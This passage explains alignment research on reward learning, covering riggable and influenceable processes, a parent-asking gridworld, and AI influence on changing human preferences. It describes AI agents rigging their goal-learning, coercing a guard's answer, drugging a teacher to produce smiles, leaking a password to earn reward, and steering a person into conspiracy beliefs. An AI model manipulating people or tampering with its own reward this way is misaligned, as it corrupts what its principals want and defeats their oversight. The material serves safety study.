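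An algebraic repair avoids the counterfactual by adding a correction to the goal after each observation, so that the average goal no longer depends on the action. Suppose action a always gives the goal R, while action b gives R or R′ with equal probability. With a as the default, the correction changes the two results of b to 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ and 1/2 R + 1/2 R′, which average to R. This makes the process unriggable, but the first of these goals penalises success at R′.

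### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small simulation. The agent starts in a 4 × 3 grid with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money, worth 10 under R_B, lies one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, lies one square south. Each move costs 0.1 under both reward functions. If the agent asks neither parent, its goal stays at 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D.

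The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent adopts the answer it would have heard if it had gone straight to the mother. The researchers also defined that answer as the correct goal. Both agents learned by trial and error in 1,000 runs for each set of beliefs. Their best policies were as follows.

| What the agent believes | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
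|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

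In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask anyway, because its process counts only an answer it has heard. The detour takes four extra moves, and going directly to the money would have scored higher under both reward functions. In the second row, the agent does not ask, because either answer would replace a goal that is easy to satisfy with one that yields little reward.

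The third row shows the unriggable but influenceable case. The father is closer, so asking him saves two moves, and the agent treats his answer as decisive. It earns 5.2 if the mother would have agreed and −0.3 if she would have disagreed. Each happens half the time, so the average is 2.45.

The counterfactual agent's advantage in that row depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as correct. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have done nothing wrong. The result still shows that an agent can pick its source of information for convenience even when it cannot shift the average answer.

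Extending the experiment shows how much the counterfactual agent's behaviour depends on the coupling. In this version, only the first parent the agent approaches will answer, and each parent says "banker" half the time. The default policy is still to ask the mother.

| Agent's model of the parents | Best plan for the counterfactual agent | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy environment | Take the money without asking | 4.9 |
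| Answers are independent | Ask the mother | 5.0 |
| Parents always agree | Ask the father and follow his advice | 5.2 |
| Parents always disagree | Ask the father and do the opposite | 5.2 |

All four models give the same odds for any question the agent can ask. The standard agent asks the father and follows his advice in every row. The repair protects the goal from the agent's actions but makes the goal depend on an assumption that the agent cannot test.

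### What an answer says about a preference

An uninfluenceable process learns some fact, but not necessarily the one the designer intended. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI that asks a guard at random and believes the answer has an uninfluenceable learning process, but its goal will be wrong half the time. It learns that either this guard is truthful and people want what the guard named, or this guard is a liar and people want the opposite.

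An AI that works out which guard is truthful before asking can still manipulate the process, though this approach seems more sensible. Suppose it expects the truthful guard to say "cake", but death would be easier to deliver. It can avoid becoming certain which guard is truthful so that it never has to accept the answer. A powerful enough AI could force the guard to say "death" instead.

*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* traces the difficulty to the link between behaviour and preference. Preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so an agent needs extra assumptions about what a person's actions reveal. Another note, *comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, relates the child's learning process to models by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter in which the user's true reward function is a separate hidden variable. To the agent, that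 variable is part of the environment. The agent never observes it directly and has only a fixed rule for estimating it from data.

The same structure appears in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The paper describes AIXI as considering every computable reward function as a hypothesis about the world, with simpler ones more probable at first. The agent can't control a reward function that is part of the hypothesis, but it may still settle on the wrong hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that a clean room is rewarded and the hypothesis that a good report from the room's sensor is rewarded can fit the same data until somebody alters the sensor.

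The causal model may also be missing an arrow from the agent's actions to the fact it is learning about. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for granting access to users who enter a password. At first, the bot can't influence whether a user knows the password. Then the designers let it send messages so that it can ask for the password. The bot can now tell users the password and let them in, so whether a user knows the password depends on what the bot does.

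A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, who also wrote a paper on counterfactual planning, argues that uninfluenceability is probably a dead end as a safety property. For example, a process might always select the same reward function, which counts how often the agent's teacher smiles. The agent can't change this goal, so the process passes both tests, but the agent still has a strong reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter would represent the teacher's state of mind separately in the causal model, so that a designer can check whether the agent has an incentive to control it.

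This objection is right that the two conditions limit only how an agent gets its goal, not what it does to achieve it. The commenter adds that if an agent's actions clearly can affect its reward function, a prior that rules this out may lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour. Treating the parents' noise as a settled fact carries this risk whenever the child could have talked them into an answer.

### Finishing the learning first

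Designers can avoid rigging by finishing the reward learning before the agent acts. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer supplies a fixed set of choices between pairs of observation sequences, and the agent maximises a proxy reward function fitted to those choices. This agent cannot rig the proxy, but the proxy only approximates what the designer wants.

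Malomgré and Simoens (2026) also separate the two stages in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They propose a reward model that people can inspect, edit, improve through repeated audits and reuse with different agents. If those audits drew on the behaviour of an agent trained with the model, that agent could regain some influence over its goal.

The need for later corrections is a difficulty for uninfluenceable learning. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must get a great deal right in advance, including the definitions of "asking" and "parent".

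### When the agent really changes the preference

So far we have assumed that there is a correct goal to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes the first one and rates it at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for the AI, including these:

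- *Real-time reward* scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. The AI converts him if it has more than two steps to work with.
- *Final reward* scores everything by the preferences Bob ends up with. The AI converts him even if it has only one step.
- *Initial reward* scores everything by the preferences Bob starts with, much as in learning a reward model first and then maximising it. The AI leaves Bob alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one.
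- *Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences Bob would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing.

The natural-shifts objective resembles the counterfactual repair, with inaction as the default policy. It needs no coupling because it weights each possible reward function only by its probability under inaction. It has the same drawback as the child example with a single noisy environment. If Bob's views would have changed at random, the AI cannot learn from later observations of him how he in particular would have changed.

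The objective can also do harm when the AI predicts those preferences correctly. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate the life if he tried it. Without the AI, he would keep wanting to be a poet, so an AI that maximises natural-shifts reward pushes him into poetry, and he ends up rating every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule: the AI may follow a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. If the comparison were with going straight to the money instead of inaction, the rule would forbid the child's detour to the mother when the direct route scores higher under both goals. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. All eight objectives either encourage some undesirable influence or forbid too much.

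They doubt that a better formula alone would solve the problem. The mathematics of Bob's example also fits a story in which the AI's influence looks welcome. The probabilities and reward functions may therefore not be enough to determine whether an AI has manipulated a person or helped them develop better preferences.
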